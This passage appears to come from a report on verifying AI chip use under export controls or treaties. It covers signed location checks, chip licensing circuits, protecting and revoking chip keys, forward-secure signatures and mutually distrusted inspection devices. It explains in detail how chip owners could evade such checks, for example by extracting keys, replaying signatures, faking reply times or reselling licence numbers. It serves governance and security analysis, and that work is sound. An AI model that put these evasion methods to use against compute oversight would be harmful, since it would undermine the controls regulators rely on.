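Some of the parts already work on a small scale. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a signed statement that resembles a workload certificate for one run. A TEE signs the measurement of a public program together with a hash of the program's input and output, so anyone can check that the program produced that output. The method doesn't cover clusters of chips or runs that the operator doesn't disclose.

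*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) comes closer to addressing the completeness problem, though its purpose is to protect users. It describes a confidential AI service that must sign a user-visible declaration of what it sends out. In one test, the researchers captured the traffic at an outside receiver and found that it matched the signed declarations.

The experiments on re-running inference and on power sensors are further from practical use. They used real GPUs, but a treaty would have to cover thousands of them working together, and their owner might spend years looking for a way to cheat.

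The central parts of the plan are still proposals. When Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025, many of the technologies they describe had yet to be built or tested under attack. In an April 2026 review, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and placed chips that meter their own computing among those that still need research and lack a working prototype. Nvidia's H100 has counters for its operations, but they are meant for debugging and are accessible through the firmware, so Ansari considers them a weak defence against an owner who wants to cheat. Ansari also considers TEEs better suited to checks on a single GPU than to checks on whole frontier training runs.

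The equipment outside the chips is not ready either. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design for a device that hashes the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. They estimate that a small team could develop a demonstration version in a few months. Harack and colleagues say researchers still need to work out a plan for the neutral data centre. They judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort.

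New chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop governance features for AI chips, and another four years for enough of those chips to be in use. If manufacturers started at the beginning of 2027, enough chips would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

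## Signed location checks and signed licences for chips

Location checks and licensing schemes also use signatures, but they need much less from a chip than a full record of its work. In a location check, the chip signs a random number, and its reply time shows the farthest away it could be. In a licensing scheme, a regulator signs a random number from the chip, and the chip stops working without that signature. Both are in demand largely because of chip smuggling. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have repeatedly found ways around the restrictions, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

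### How a reply limits distance

*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) is an overview of location checks written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. O'Gara and colleagues describe the basic method, in which a server run by the verifier in a known place sends the chip a fresh challenge and starts a clock. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and replies. The server stops the clock, then checks the signature.

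Suppose the round trip takes 10 milliseconds. Light travels about 3,000 km through a vacuum in that time, and the message had to go out and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light in optical fibre moves at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km if the signal travelled only through fibre.

Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore at its nearest point. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 13 milliseconds, it cannot be in mainland China, whatever route the signal took. The time limit is tighter for a data centre 150 km from a border, where chips would have to answer a server next door within 1 millisecond.

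The owner can delay a reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the regulator can assume a chip is somewhere forbidden if its replies are too slow to rule that out. The challenge has to be unpredictable, because otherwise the owner could collect the chip's signature in advance and have a computer near the server send it at the right moment.

### Getting from a limit to a location

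Internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, so a chip across town may look hundreds of kilometres away. To get tighter estimates, some systems divide the delay by a typical internet speed, and others fit a formula to local conditions. Both methods lose the guarantee that comes from the speed of light. If the verifier assumes that all signals travel through fibre, an owner 1,400 km away could reply over a faster radio link in 9.3 milliseconds, making the chip appear to be 930 km away. O'Gara and colleagues warn that satellite links and private cables could have a similar effect.

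With several servers, the verifier can draw a circle around each one and look for the chip where the circles overlap. Some methods still work if an attacker controls a share of the servers, for example by tampering with their clocks.

The time the chip spends signing also adds to the distance limit, at 150 km per millisecond. The full attestation that Schambach and colleagues timed at 1.16 seconds would give a limit of 174,000 km, which is too large to exclude any place on Earth. Cryptographers can keep the slow signature out of the timed exchange. The chip picks a secret random number beforehand and sends a signed hash of it. When the challenge arrives, the chip combines it with the secret number in one very fast operation and replies immediately. It signs the whole exchange afterwards.

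Satellite navigation is another way to check a chip's location, but attackers can fake GPS signals. Europe's Galileo system has authenticated signals that may be harder to fake. The owner would have to install an antenna, and the chip might need a secure clock nearby to detect replayed recordings of signals.

### When the key is somewhere else

The timing sets a maximum distance to whatever device used the private key. If the owner copies the key onto a laptop in Singapore, the laptop will pass every check while the chip runs in Shenzhen. Location checks therefore work only if owners cannot read their chips' keys. The key also has to be inside the AI chip. If it were in a separate security chip on the circuit board, the owner could leave that part in Singapore and ship the rest to Shenzhen.

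A correct location also doesn't show who is using the chip. Some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres, as The Standard notes, and those chips would pass a location check.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported in December that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. The software was to be an optional update and used the GPUs' confidential-computing functions. Nvidia now offers location tracking in Fleet Intelligence, a tool that foreign companies will have to use if they rent out its chips. The customer installs an open-source program that sends data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On the two newest generations, Blackwell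 and Vera Rubin, the tool also provides cryptographic attestation.

The software estimates location partly from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which adds that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive every customer's location data. TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia has not said when the requirement takes effect or exactly how audits will establish a chip's location. Without those details, it is hard to judge how easily an owner could fake a chip's location.

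The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some form of tracking compulsory. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent the act needed agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measure will probably become law, but it hasn't yet.

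The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad have a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventories, but it does not insist on signed replies. The committee's March text gave the department up to a year and let it choose among several methods, including periodic on-site audits. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can move the evidence before the auditors arrive. Replies from the chips themselves would be the hardest method to evade. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that in September the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, found they would also be the cheapest.

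The chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about this account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100. The basic technique looks feasible, but prototypes show little about how well it would work against organised smugglers.

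### Chips that need a signed licence

Under the Act, the government might learn that a chip is in the wrong country but would have no way to turn it off. According to Infobae, Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it themselves. Chip functions have been licensed before. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of Intel On Demand, which unlocks certain functions of Intel's chips for customers who buy a licence.

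The roles can also be reversed, so that the regulator signs and the chip checks the signature. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each AI chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data, and works as follows.

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so its function is off.
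2. The block generates a fresh 128-bit random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to the regulator.
3. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence for that number with its private key.
4. The block checks the signature with the regulator's public key, which is part of the circuit itself, and makes sure that the licence matches its number.
5. If both checks succeed, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance. Each operation uses up one unit, and at zero the function stops.

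The chip has to stop by default because no regulator could reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded room with no internet connection. The blocks in this design hold no secrets, so an attacker gains nothing by reading them out.

An owner might save old licences in the hope that a block will repeat a number. Petrie puts the chance that a new number matches any earlier licence at about 10^-25, assuming 36 × 10^12 earlier licences. That total is based on a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day for five years, which actually gives 3.65 × 10^12 licences and a chance of about 10^-26. The published estimate would be right with 10,000 blocks per chip. Even at 10^-25, an owner who drew a billion new numbers every second for a century would have about a one in three million chance of a match.

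This assumes that the numbers are random, but the owner, who controls the chip's power and cooling, may try to interfere with the generator. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness. Some blocks could instead use a permanent identifier followed by a counter, which never repeats. The counter would record each licence by permanently changing one bit of memory, so daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 bits. But writing those bits requires a high voltage from outside the block, and an attacker might be able to cut it off.

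The large number of blocks is meant to defeat physical attacks. Someone who edits a circuit with an ion beam might disable one block, but to use the chip they would have to disable most of them without damaging the working circuits beside them. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Auditors would have to examine the layout, because an owner could write programs that use only the parts of the chip that no block controls.

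The main design relies on ECDSA alone. In case someone breaks it, Petrie proposes mixing in blocks that use other algorithms, and some that use no cryptography. In one version, a block and the regulator share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must reveal 50 that the block picks at random. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the secret bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. At one guess a second, trying all 2^25 combinations would take about a year. Unlike the main design, these blocks contain secrets that an attacker with a laboratory might extract.

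A random number also doesn't identify the chip that made it. Suppose a company has licences for 1,000 chips and secretly sells 200 of the chips abroad. The buyer can send the numbers from those chips to the company, which passes them to the regulator as if it still had the chips. The licences still cap how many chips can run, but they don't show where they are. To stop this, each chip would have to sign its numbers with its own private key and pass a location check before the regulator renewed its licence.

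### Who holds the licensing key

Anyone who steals the regulator's private key can issue unlimited licences. Destroying every copy would be just as serious, because all the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places to prevent such a loss, though each copy gives thieves another target. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from a theft.

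The main safeguard is to require several signers. Suppose five organisations each hold a key, and the chips accept a licence with any three valid signatures. If a thief has a 1% chance of getting each key, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least three is about one in 100,000. The chips would also keep running if two organisations lost their keys. If all five had to sign, the thief's chance would drop to one in 10 billion. But if each organisation had a 1% chance of being out of action, independently of the others, the chips would have a 4.9% chance of getting no licence. These figures are too optimistic if the organisations store their keys in the same kind of device, since one flaw could expose them all.

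Whoever controls the key could also abuse it, for example by refusing licences to an ally during a trade dispute. Petrie's paper leaves open how regulators should decide whom to license, but it mentions schemes in which several parties must agree. Two rival states cannot solve the problem by sharing control between themselves. If every licence needs both signatures, either state can shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign, and if one signature is enough, each state can license its own chips without the other's consent.

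Adding three neutral organisations and requiring any three of the five signatures would break the deadlock. A state could then run its chips over its rival's objection, but only if two of the neutral organisations agreed. The rivals would still have to find three organisations that both consider neutral.

Nvidia's chief security officer argued in August 2025 that building kill switches into chips would be "a gift to hackers", according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). The objection is weaker against Petrie's design, because its chips have no "off" command for a hacker to send. Someone who broke into the licensing service could still block renewals, and the chips would stop as their allowances ran out.

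### Outages

An ordinary network failure would have the same effect as blocked renewals. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a backup. Couriers would also make licensing possible at sites that keep their machines offline, where a timed location check over the internet cannot work. Longer licences give honest owners more time to restore a connection, but also let an owner who has lost the regulator's approval keep using the chips for longer.

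They don't help after a power cut, however, because every block's allowance returns to zero when the chip restarts. This reset is useful if a thief unplugs the chip and takes it away. But if a storm cuts off both a data centre's electricity and its communications, the chips will not work when the power returns, even if their licences had days left. A hospital or an air force that depended on those chips would need another way to get licences quickly.

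High-security data centres may also object to sending out random numbers, because nobody can tell them apart from encrypted data. A chip with a back door could send pieces of a secret model as its "random" numbers. Petrie estimates that the numbers total about 10 kilobytes. If that is the amount each chip sends per renewal, 10,000 chips renewing twice a day could leak a 140-gigabyte model in just under two years.

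## Protecting a machine's key, and what follows when it is stolen

Chip registries, workload certificates and location checks all fail if someone copies a chip's private key onto another computer. The owner of an AI chip may want to extract its key in order to sign false records of the owner's own work, whereas a bank that keeps signing keys in its own vault wants them to stay secret. The owner also has the chip for years, can buy spares to practise on, and can work uninterrupted. Pay-television companies have a similar problem, since they send cards containing secret keys to viewers who may want to watch without paying.

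How much protection a chip needs depends on who owns it, and Ansari distinguishes three levels of attacker. Companies that want to avoid reporting will mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and software. Well-funded groups outside government can also buy equipment that measures or disturbs a chip while it runs. States have laboratories that can open a chip and read or edit its circuits. Ansari thinks even a state could not plausibly do this to thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about a back door added during production.

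### What each protection is meant to withstand

| Protection | Meant to withstand | Weakness if the owner is the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated security chip | Malicious software on the main processor | The owner can reach the chip and its wiring |
| Memory encryption | Other software on the server, and thieves who remove memory chips | It does not promise to resist every physical attack on a running server |
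| Tamper-evident seal | Nothing, but it shows afterwards that someone opened the case | Somebody else has to inspect it |
| Enclosure that erases the key | Anyone who opens the case, including the owner | A good laboratory may find a way in without triggering it |
| Guarded site | Outsiders and most employees | The guards may work for the owner |

Intel (2026) describes three schemes for memory encryption. The first uses one key for the whole memory, and the second can use different keys for different parts of it. The third, which only some processors support, also stores a check value of about 28 bits with each small block of data. If someone alters a block, the processor reports an error unless the old check value happens to fit the new data, which has a chance of one in hundreds of millions. The check values use space that would otherwise hold error-correcting codes, so the server is worse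 at repairing accidental memory faults.

An enclosure that erases the key when breached comes closest to a defense against the machine's own owner. In a design by Petrie and colleagues that Ansari reviews, a separate processor sits inside the enclosure and monitors all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. If sensors detect an intrusion, the device wipes its keys and can blow fuses to disable the chip permanently. The designers expect that reaching a high standard of physical security could take several years.

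Ansari considers this approach easier to defend than Petrie's plan for thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block is limited to about 40,000 transistors, which may leave too little room for defences against power measurements and voltage disturbances. A single enclosure can concentrate those defences in one place, but it must also tolerate rough handling and let out the heat of an AI chip, around 700 watts for an H100. If one enclosure in 1,000 destroyed its key by mistake each year, a data centre with 10,000 chips would lose ten keys a year, and somebody would have to inspect and re-register those chips.

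Guards can protect a server that has no such enclosure. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. An outsider would struggle to bring in equipment unnoticed, but an employee with the right access might not. A regulator checking Google could not rely on these guards, because they answer to Google. It would need guards who answer to both parties, as at the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose.

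### What Intel and AMD promise

*Proof of Cloud* notes that in October 2025 academic researchers reported extracting attestation keys from up-to-date servers, using inexpensive equipment and physical access. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) says the work does not change the company's earlier position that it does not promise protection against such physical attacks. AMD takes the same view of its own processors.

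Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." Intel can reply that it had already stated the limits of its memory encryption. The disagreement matters less to an ordinary cloud customer, who can reasonably assume that a large provider won't risk its reputation by attacking its own servers.

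A regulator checking that provider can't assume this. If the company has unsupervised access to its servers, a valid attestation is good evidence that outside hackers haven't tampered with them, but much weaker evidence that the company hasn't. The manufacturers don't regard the problem as a fault in their products, so the regulator can't wait for a fix and needs inspections, guards or different hardware. It can't rely on the GPU's attestation either, since SecurityWeek reports that the researchers also undermined Nvidia's, which depends on the processor's.

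Intel and AMD did not change their position on server processors in 2026. When researchers disclosed another physical attack in September, both companies again called it outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Intel announced that it will drop SGX, the older of its two TEE designs, after its next generation of server processors, but did not give security as the reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. It promised better attestation for TDX, its newer design, but gave no date.

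AMD went further with a different product, announcing in November versions of its Versal chips with a layer of sensors bonded to the back of the silicon. The chip will not start if someone tampers with the layer or removes it. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, samples are due in the second half of 2027, and AMD warns that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof". These are not server processors or large AI chips, but one might suit a separate device that signs records for a regulator. Such a device would be easier to protect than every GPU in a data centre.

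### Noticing a theft

Nobody can tell from a signature whether it was made with a copied key, so a theft has to be discovered some other way. A bank will report a theft it discovers, but a company won't report that it has extracted the key from its own chip.

A careless thief might still leave contradictions, such as two different records with the same number, or a chip that appears to have worked 900 hours in a 720-hour month. A careful company would avoid both by having a laptop sign all the records with the chip's stolen key while the chip does secret work. If those records describe work that never took place, re-running a sample of them should expose the fraud.

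An inspector at the data centre can also read the chip's signature counter. If the counter shows 40,000 and the company has submitted 40,500 records, something else signed at least 500 of them. The company could hide this by having the chip sign 500 dummy records and throwing them away, so a matching count is only weak reassurance. A broken seal may be the clearest evidence of theft, if the seals are hard to copy and somebody checks them.

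### How revocation reaches verifiers

Once someone discovers a theft, the issuer of the chip's key certificate can revoke it. The issuer usually adds the certificate's serial number to a signed list that verifiers download at intervals. Some issuers also answer online queries about individual certificates.

Suppose a company extracts a key on 1 March and an inspector discovers this on 1 September. The issuer publishes a new list on 3 September, and a verifier that updates weekly gets it by 10 September. More frequent inspections could shorten this delay by months, whereas faster downloads would shorten it by only a few days.

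Verifiers also have to check the revocation list. In Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, a tutorial on checking Intel attestations, the user turns on the revocation check with a separate option. Someone who omits it could accept a revoked key, much as common photo-checking tools accepted Nikon's revoked certificates. A verifier that cannot get a recent list should reject the signature, because otherwise a cheat could keep using a stolen key by blocking the download. A regulator should also keep its own list, in case the manufacturer is slow or unwilling to act.

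Revocation works fastest when a machine needs permission to start. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a system from the company OPAQUE that keeps a model's weights encrypted until a key broker has checked the server's attestation and looked for revocations. A server with a revoked certificate cannot get the decryption key at its next launch.

### Why each chip should have its own key

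Separate keys let a verifier reject one chip and still accept the rest, and they also limit what a thief gains. One chip can account for at most 720 of the data centre's 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, so a company that wanted to hide a job on 2,000 chips would need 2,000 stolen keys. Because cheap equipment can extract a key, this is less of an obstacle than it would be if each theft required a laboratory.

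This limit applies only if the verifier tracks individual chips. If a service accepts any genuine processor, a thief can use one stolen key to imitate any number of machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that every blockchain network that published a response to the 2025 findings either already restricted who could run its servers or added restrictions. A regulator can do the same by accepting only keys in its chip registry.

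The regulator may suspect a whole site without knowing which keys the company has copied. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, suggest that a company signing statements about who owns its machines use a separate intermediate certificate for each fleet or batch. Revoking that certificate cancels every statement under it. The same arrangement would work for chip keys, though after a revocation, chips in the batch whose keys weren't copied would need new certificates. If the thief has copied a permanent device secret, a new certificate isn't enough, because the thief can calculate any new key that depends only on that secret.

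### Which old records survive

When a stolen key is revoked, someone must decide what to do with the records it signed before the theft. The date inside a record is not proof that it was signed before then, because a thief who gets the key in June can sign a record dated March, and the signature will be just as valid as a real one from March.

The verifier can still trust an old record only if evidence from outside the machine shows that the record existed before the theft. This could be a timestamp, an entry in a transparency log or a Merkle root that both states exchanged at the time. The verifier also needs to know the earliest date the theft could have happened. Suppose inspectors found the chip's seal intact on 15 April and broken on 10 June. If the seal is reliable, records in a root exchanged by 15 April can't have been forged with the stolen key. Later records are doubtful, even if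 the company made most of them honestly.

An entry in a revocation list can give the date on which the key probably became unsafe, as well as the date of revocation. The regulator should set the earlier date from its own inspections, since the company might prefer one that keeps its forgeries valid or discards inconvenient records.

### Forward-secure signatures

A forward-secure signature scheme protects records signed before a key is stolen. It regularly replaces the private key and erases the previous one, while the public key stays the same. Ross Anderson proposed the idea in a 1997 lecture, and Mihir Bellare and Sara Miner published a formal definition and a scheme in 1999.

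1. The chip starts with a secret for day 1. From this it can calculate the secrets for all later days, each by hashing the one before.
2. In the factory, it runs through ten years of secrets, derives a key pair from each, and puts the 3,652 public keys in a Merkle tree. The manufacturer certifies the root.
3. Each day, the chip signs with that day's private key. It attaches the public key and the 12 hashes, or 384 bytes, that connect it to the root.
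4. At midnight, the chip hashes the current secret to get the next one, then erases the old secret and the old private key.

Someone who breaks in on day 200 gets that day's secret and can calculate the keys for day 201 onwards. Calculating the key for day 199 would require reversing the hash function, which is infeasible. So the thief can forge future records but not past ones, and the regulator still has to revoke the key.

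Erasing a key helps only if the key cannot be recovered. Many of the chips described earlier calculate their keys from a permanent device secret each time they start, so a thief who got that secret could recreate every day's key. A forward-secure chip therefore needs rewritable memory that the owner cannot read or restore to an earlier state.

The owner could also try to stop the chip's clock. If the clock still read day 100 on day 300, the chip would sign backdated records. To prevent this, the regulator could send a challenge every day and require an answer signed with that day's key. The chip would have to advance to that key to answer, and it couldn't return to earlier ones.

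Exchanging Merkle roots seems the better basic protection, because it works with existing chips and still protects records if the signature algorithm fails. Forward security usefully adds protection for records made since the last exchange. With monthly exchanges, a theft on the 25th puts more than three weeks of records in doubt. Changing the signing key daily as well would limit the doubt to records from the 25th onwards, if the regulator can establish the date of the theft.

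### Proof of Cloud

Some designers want evidence that the chip is in a place where nobody will attack it, instead of making the chip harder to attack. An ordinary attestation identifies the processor and its software but not the building it is in. *Proof of Cloud*, published in October 2025, adds a second signed statement, from a TPM whose key the cloud company has certified.

1. The verifier sends a challenge to the protected virtual machine.
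2. The processor signs the challenge and its measurements of the software.
3. The TPM signs the same challenge with its own measurements, some of which cover the same software.
4. The verifier, or a program inside the virtual machine, checks that the measurements agree.

Two machines running the same software would produce the same measurements, so a cheat might combine a processor in a basement with a TPM in a real data centre. To prevent this when a customer controls the server's underlying software, the design includes a hash of the key that signs the TPM's statement in the processor's attestation. That key works only if the server started with the expected software. The researchers built the system on Intel servers in Google's cloud. AMD's processors currently lack some of the measurements it needs.

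Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements are simpler. The cloud company signs a statement that a particular machine belongs to it, and the verifier checks that the machine's identifier in the statement matches the one in the attestation. Google offers a similar check through a public registry, which shows a machine's zone and when Google last renewed the machine's attestation certificates. Flashbots, a blockchain research company that helped develop *Proof of Cloud*, has added Google's check to its verification software.

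A separate alliance, also called Proof of Cloud, uses human witnesses. At its first ceremony, members checked five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb, according to zkVerify (2025), one of the participants. Checking millions of AI chips this way would be slow, but inspectors could do something similar while registering them.

All these methods can go out of date. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) warn in *Mind the Gap* that a dishonest operator could remove an endorsed machine from its data centre, and that the machine would keep passing checks until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its inventory. Intel's software gives endorsements a default life of five years, so a machine removed after one year could pass for another four. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods.

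An endorsement also adds little if the cloud company that signs it is the prover, but Intel's format allows someone other than the owner to sign. A regulator could issue 30-day endorsements and renew them only after inspectors or jointly controlled cameras confirm that the machines are still there.

### Tamper evidence instead of tamper-proofing

No one can promise that a chip will resist a state's best laboratory for ten years, but Ansari argues that it doesn't have to. For companies and other non-state attackers, breaking the protection only has to cost more than following the rules. For states, the aim should be for an attack to leave evidence that inspectors can find later. Ansari compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors use seals and cameras to detect the diversion of nuclear material but cannot physically prevent it.

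The argument is strongest when cheating requires many chips, because inspectors can then rely on random samples, even if they sometimes miss signs of tampering. If a company has tampered with 100 of its 10,000 chips and inspectors miss the signs half the time, they need to examine about 600 chips for a 95% chance of detecting at least one, compared with 300 if they never missed. That is still manageable, and it doesn't require a chip that nobody can open.

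Seals will also break for innocent reasons. If 5% of the chips need repairs each year, the data centre will open 500 chips legitimately, and a cheat could pass off an attack as another repair. Inspectors would have to attend repairs, watch them on camera, or treat any chip opened unobserved as untrusted until they had examined it and given it a new key. An attack that leaves no visible trace would defeat the approach, so the hardware must still resist tampering enough that an attacker has to damage it visibly.

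Tamper evidence also helps only where inspectors can look for it. A smuggler does not care whether a stolen chip has a broken seal, because no inspector will see it. Chips that must stop working without a licence therefore need much stronger physical protection than chips in a data centre that inspectors visit every month.

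## Whether rival states could rely on the same signing hardware

Suppose a Chinese company runs AI chips that an American company designed, and each chip signs records of its work under a treaty between the two countries. The US government has to worry that the Chinese company has extracted the keys and is signing false records. The Chinese government has to worry that the designer built in a hidden function that leaks secrets or shuts the chips down. When American companies run the same chips, the Chinese government has even less reason to believe the signatures, because the designer, the owner and their government are all American.

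### Where the distrust comes from

Both governments can check a signature with the same public key, so the dispute is about whether to trust the machine that made it. The chip maker's root key is one source of doubt, since whoever controls it can certify chips that don't exist. Baker and colleagues list several others and suggest a check for each.

| What a state has to trust | How the other side could cheat | Proposed check |
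|---|---|---|
| Design | The designer hides a back door in the circuits | Disclose the design, let outside experts attack it, and prove small parts correct mathematically |
| Fabrication | The factory builds something different from the design | Take apart and scan a random sample of chips, or oversee production |
| Firmware-update keys | The designer signs firmware that falsifies records | Revoke the designer's key and let a trusted party approve updates |
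| Reference values | The designer lists the hash of compromised firmware as approved | Both sides calculate the values together by simulating a correct start-up |
| Stated speed | The designer understates it, which leaves room for hidden work | Compare the chip with known ones, or work out its speed from the circuits |

To scan a chip, a laboratory strips off one layer at a time and photographs each with an electron microscope. Inspectors then check that the photographs match the factory drawings and that the circuits in the drawings do what the designer claims. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so to save time a laboratory could take 100 chips and strip each to a different depth. This works well if the factory altered every chip, but if it altered only a few, the laboratory will find the change only if it happens to strip one of those chips to an affected layer.

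Some back doors may not be visible under a microscope. Researchers have made one by changing the chemical impurities in the silicon, without adding components or altering the layout. Destructive tests of hardware samples may also be impractical for now. They belong to the highest level of a four-level scheme for auditing AI that Ansari cites, and the experts who devised the scheme consider that level not yet feasible.

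The check on reference values is somewhat circular, because the two sides need a computer they both trust to run the simulation. If the scans find a flaw in the circuits, the owners may need new chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### An open processor in a sealed enclosure

One response is to leave the AI chip untrusted and add a smaller processor that both sides can audit. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) call this a guarantee processor in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. It is the monitoring processor that Ansari reviewed, which is sealed in a key-erasing enclosure. Its design and software would be public, which is easier for a manufacturer to accept than publishing the design of the AI chip.

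The processor signs statements about the chip's work. To show that training a model took less than a set amount of computing, each processor counts its chip's operations and attaches the count to any data it sends to another chip. Each chip's count has to stay separate. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If A adds B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips did only 3,000 operations. With separate counts, the last processor can add them up and sign a statement that the total is below the limit, without revealing the total.

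Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest three ways to make the processor itself trustworthy:

- Inspectors scan randomly chosen processors and compare them with the public design.
- The designers use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers configure after it leaves the factory. Its regular structure makes alterations easier to spot. The two sides can also choose among many equivalent configurations, so the factory can't predict where to put a back door.
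- Each enclosure contains three processors from different manufacturers. All three do the same work, and the majority decides.

If each enclosure held an American, a Chinese and a neutral processor, a back door in just one of them could not produce a false statement. But with more processors, someone would have more chances to sabotage the chip. Firmware updates would need signatures from an agreed number of parties, so the designer could not change the firmware alone.

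The guarantee processor needs to be both simple enough to audit and powerful enough to check the AI chip's work. It monitors what enters and leaves the chip, but it has to repeat some of the calculations to verify that the chip performed them. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match the speed of one of the 192 main processing units on a Blackwell GPU. A processor that fast is much harder to audit than one that only hashes and signs.

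The hardware would also take years to arrive. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, but they estimate that versions built into AI chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, measured from when a manufacturer starts work to when the new chips replace the old ones in frontier AI development. Adding enclosures and processors to existing chips would be faster, but the first versions would come from factories that no foreign inspector had supervised.

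### Separate devices that check each other

Cankaya's 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, recommends that researchers mostly stop trying to build complex chips that two rival states can both trust. Nuclear arms controllers spent three decades trying to build mutually trusted chips and succeeded only with extremely simple ones. The paper quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in electronics. The test-ban seismometers are an easier case because the host can read everything they send.

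In Cankaya's design, each state trusts only its own devices, and the devices check each other. If the United States were inspecting a Chinese data centre, it would work like this:

1. Glass splitters copy the light on the cables that connect the AI servers to the outside world. One copy goes to an American device called a network tap. The Chinese operator keeps a record of the same traffic.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in small groups of packets, without interpreting it, and sends out signed hashes.
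3. Another splitter gives the operator a copy of what the tap sends. The operator calculates the same hashes from its own record, which confirms that the tap is not leaking secrets.
4. A Chinese gateway receives the hashes and sends them on with new light pulses and different timing, in case the tap hid a message in the light itself. The tap gets a copy back and confirms that the gateway changed nothing.
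5. Both countries store the hashes.

Here the signing key belongs to the verifier, so the Chinese operator gains nothing by extracting keys from its AI chips. The signature stops the operator from altering or replacing hashes on their way to Washington. However, the operator can check the hashes by recalculating them, but it can't recalculate an American signature, so the signature could hide data. In ECDSA, one message has many valid signatures, and a malicious tap could send secret data by choosing among them. RSA with the older padding avoids this because each message has only one valid signature.

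Later, the Americans pick some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the original data. The data go to a small, isolated group of computers inside the data centre, including at least one trusted by each country and one trusted by a third party. These computers check the data against the hashes, re-run the job and test whether it broke any rules. They release a result only if they all get the same one. The data never leave the site. Under the proposal by Harack and colleagues, they would go to a neutral data centre in encrypted form.

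What both sides have to trust is then mostly glass and walls. A simple splitter is two fibres fused together, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. The design even makes some use of untrusted GPUs. If Beijing is inspecting an American site, it may need Nvidia chips to repeat the work quickly. A small Chinese computer can give the GPU only the inputs and compare the answer itself, so a dishonest GPU isn't told which answer would support the American claim. (The inputs need checking too, because someone could hide the desired answer in them.)

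The two sides don't need a shared random number generator either. Cankaya and colleagues use a digital coin flip. In the usual version, each side commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and they combine the two, so neither can bias the result.

### Guards and inspections

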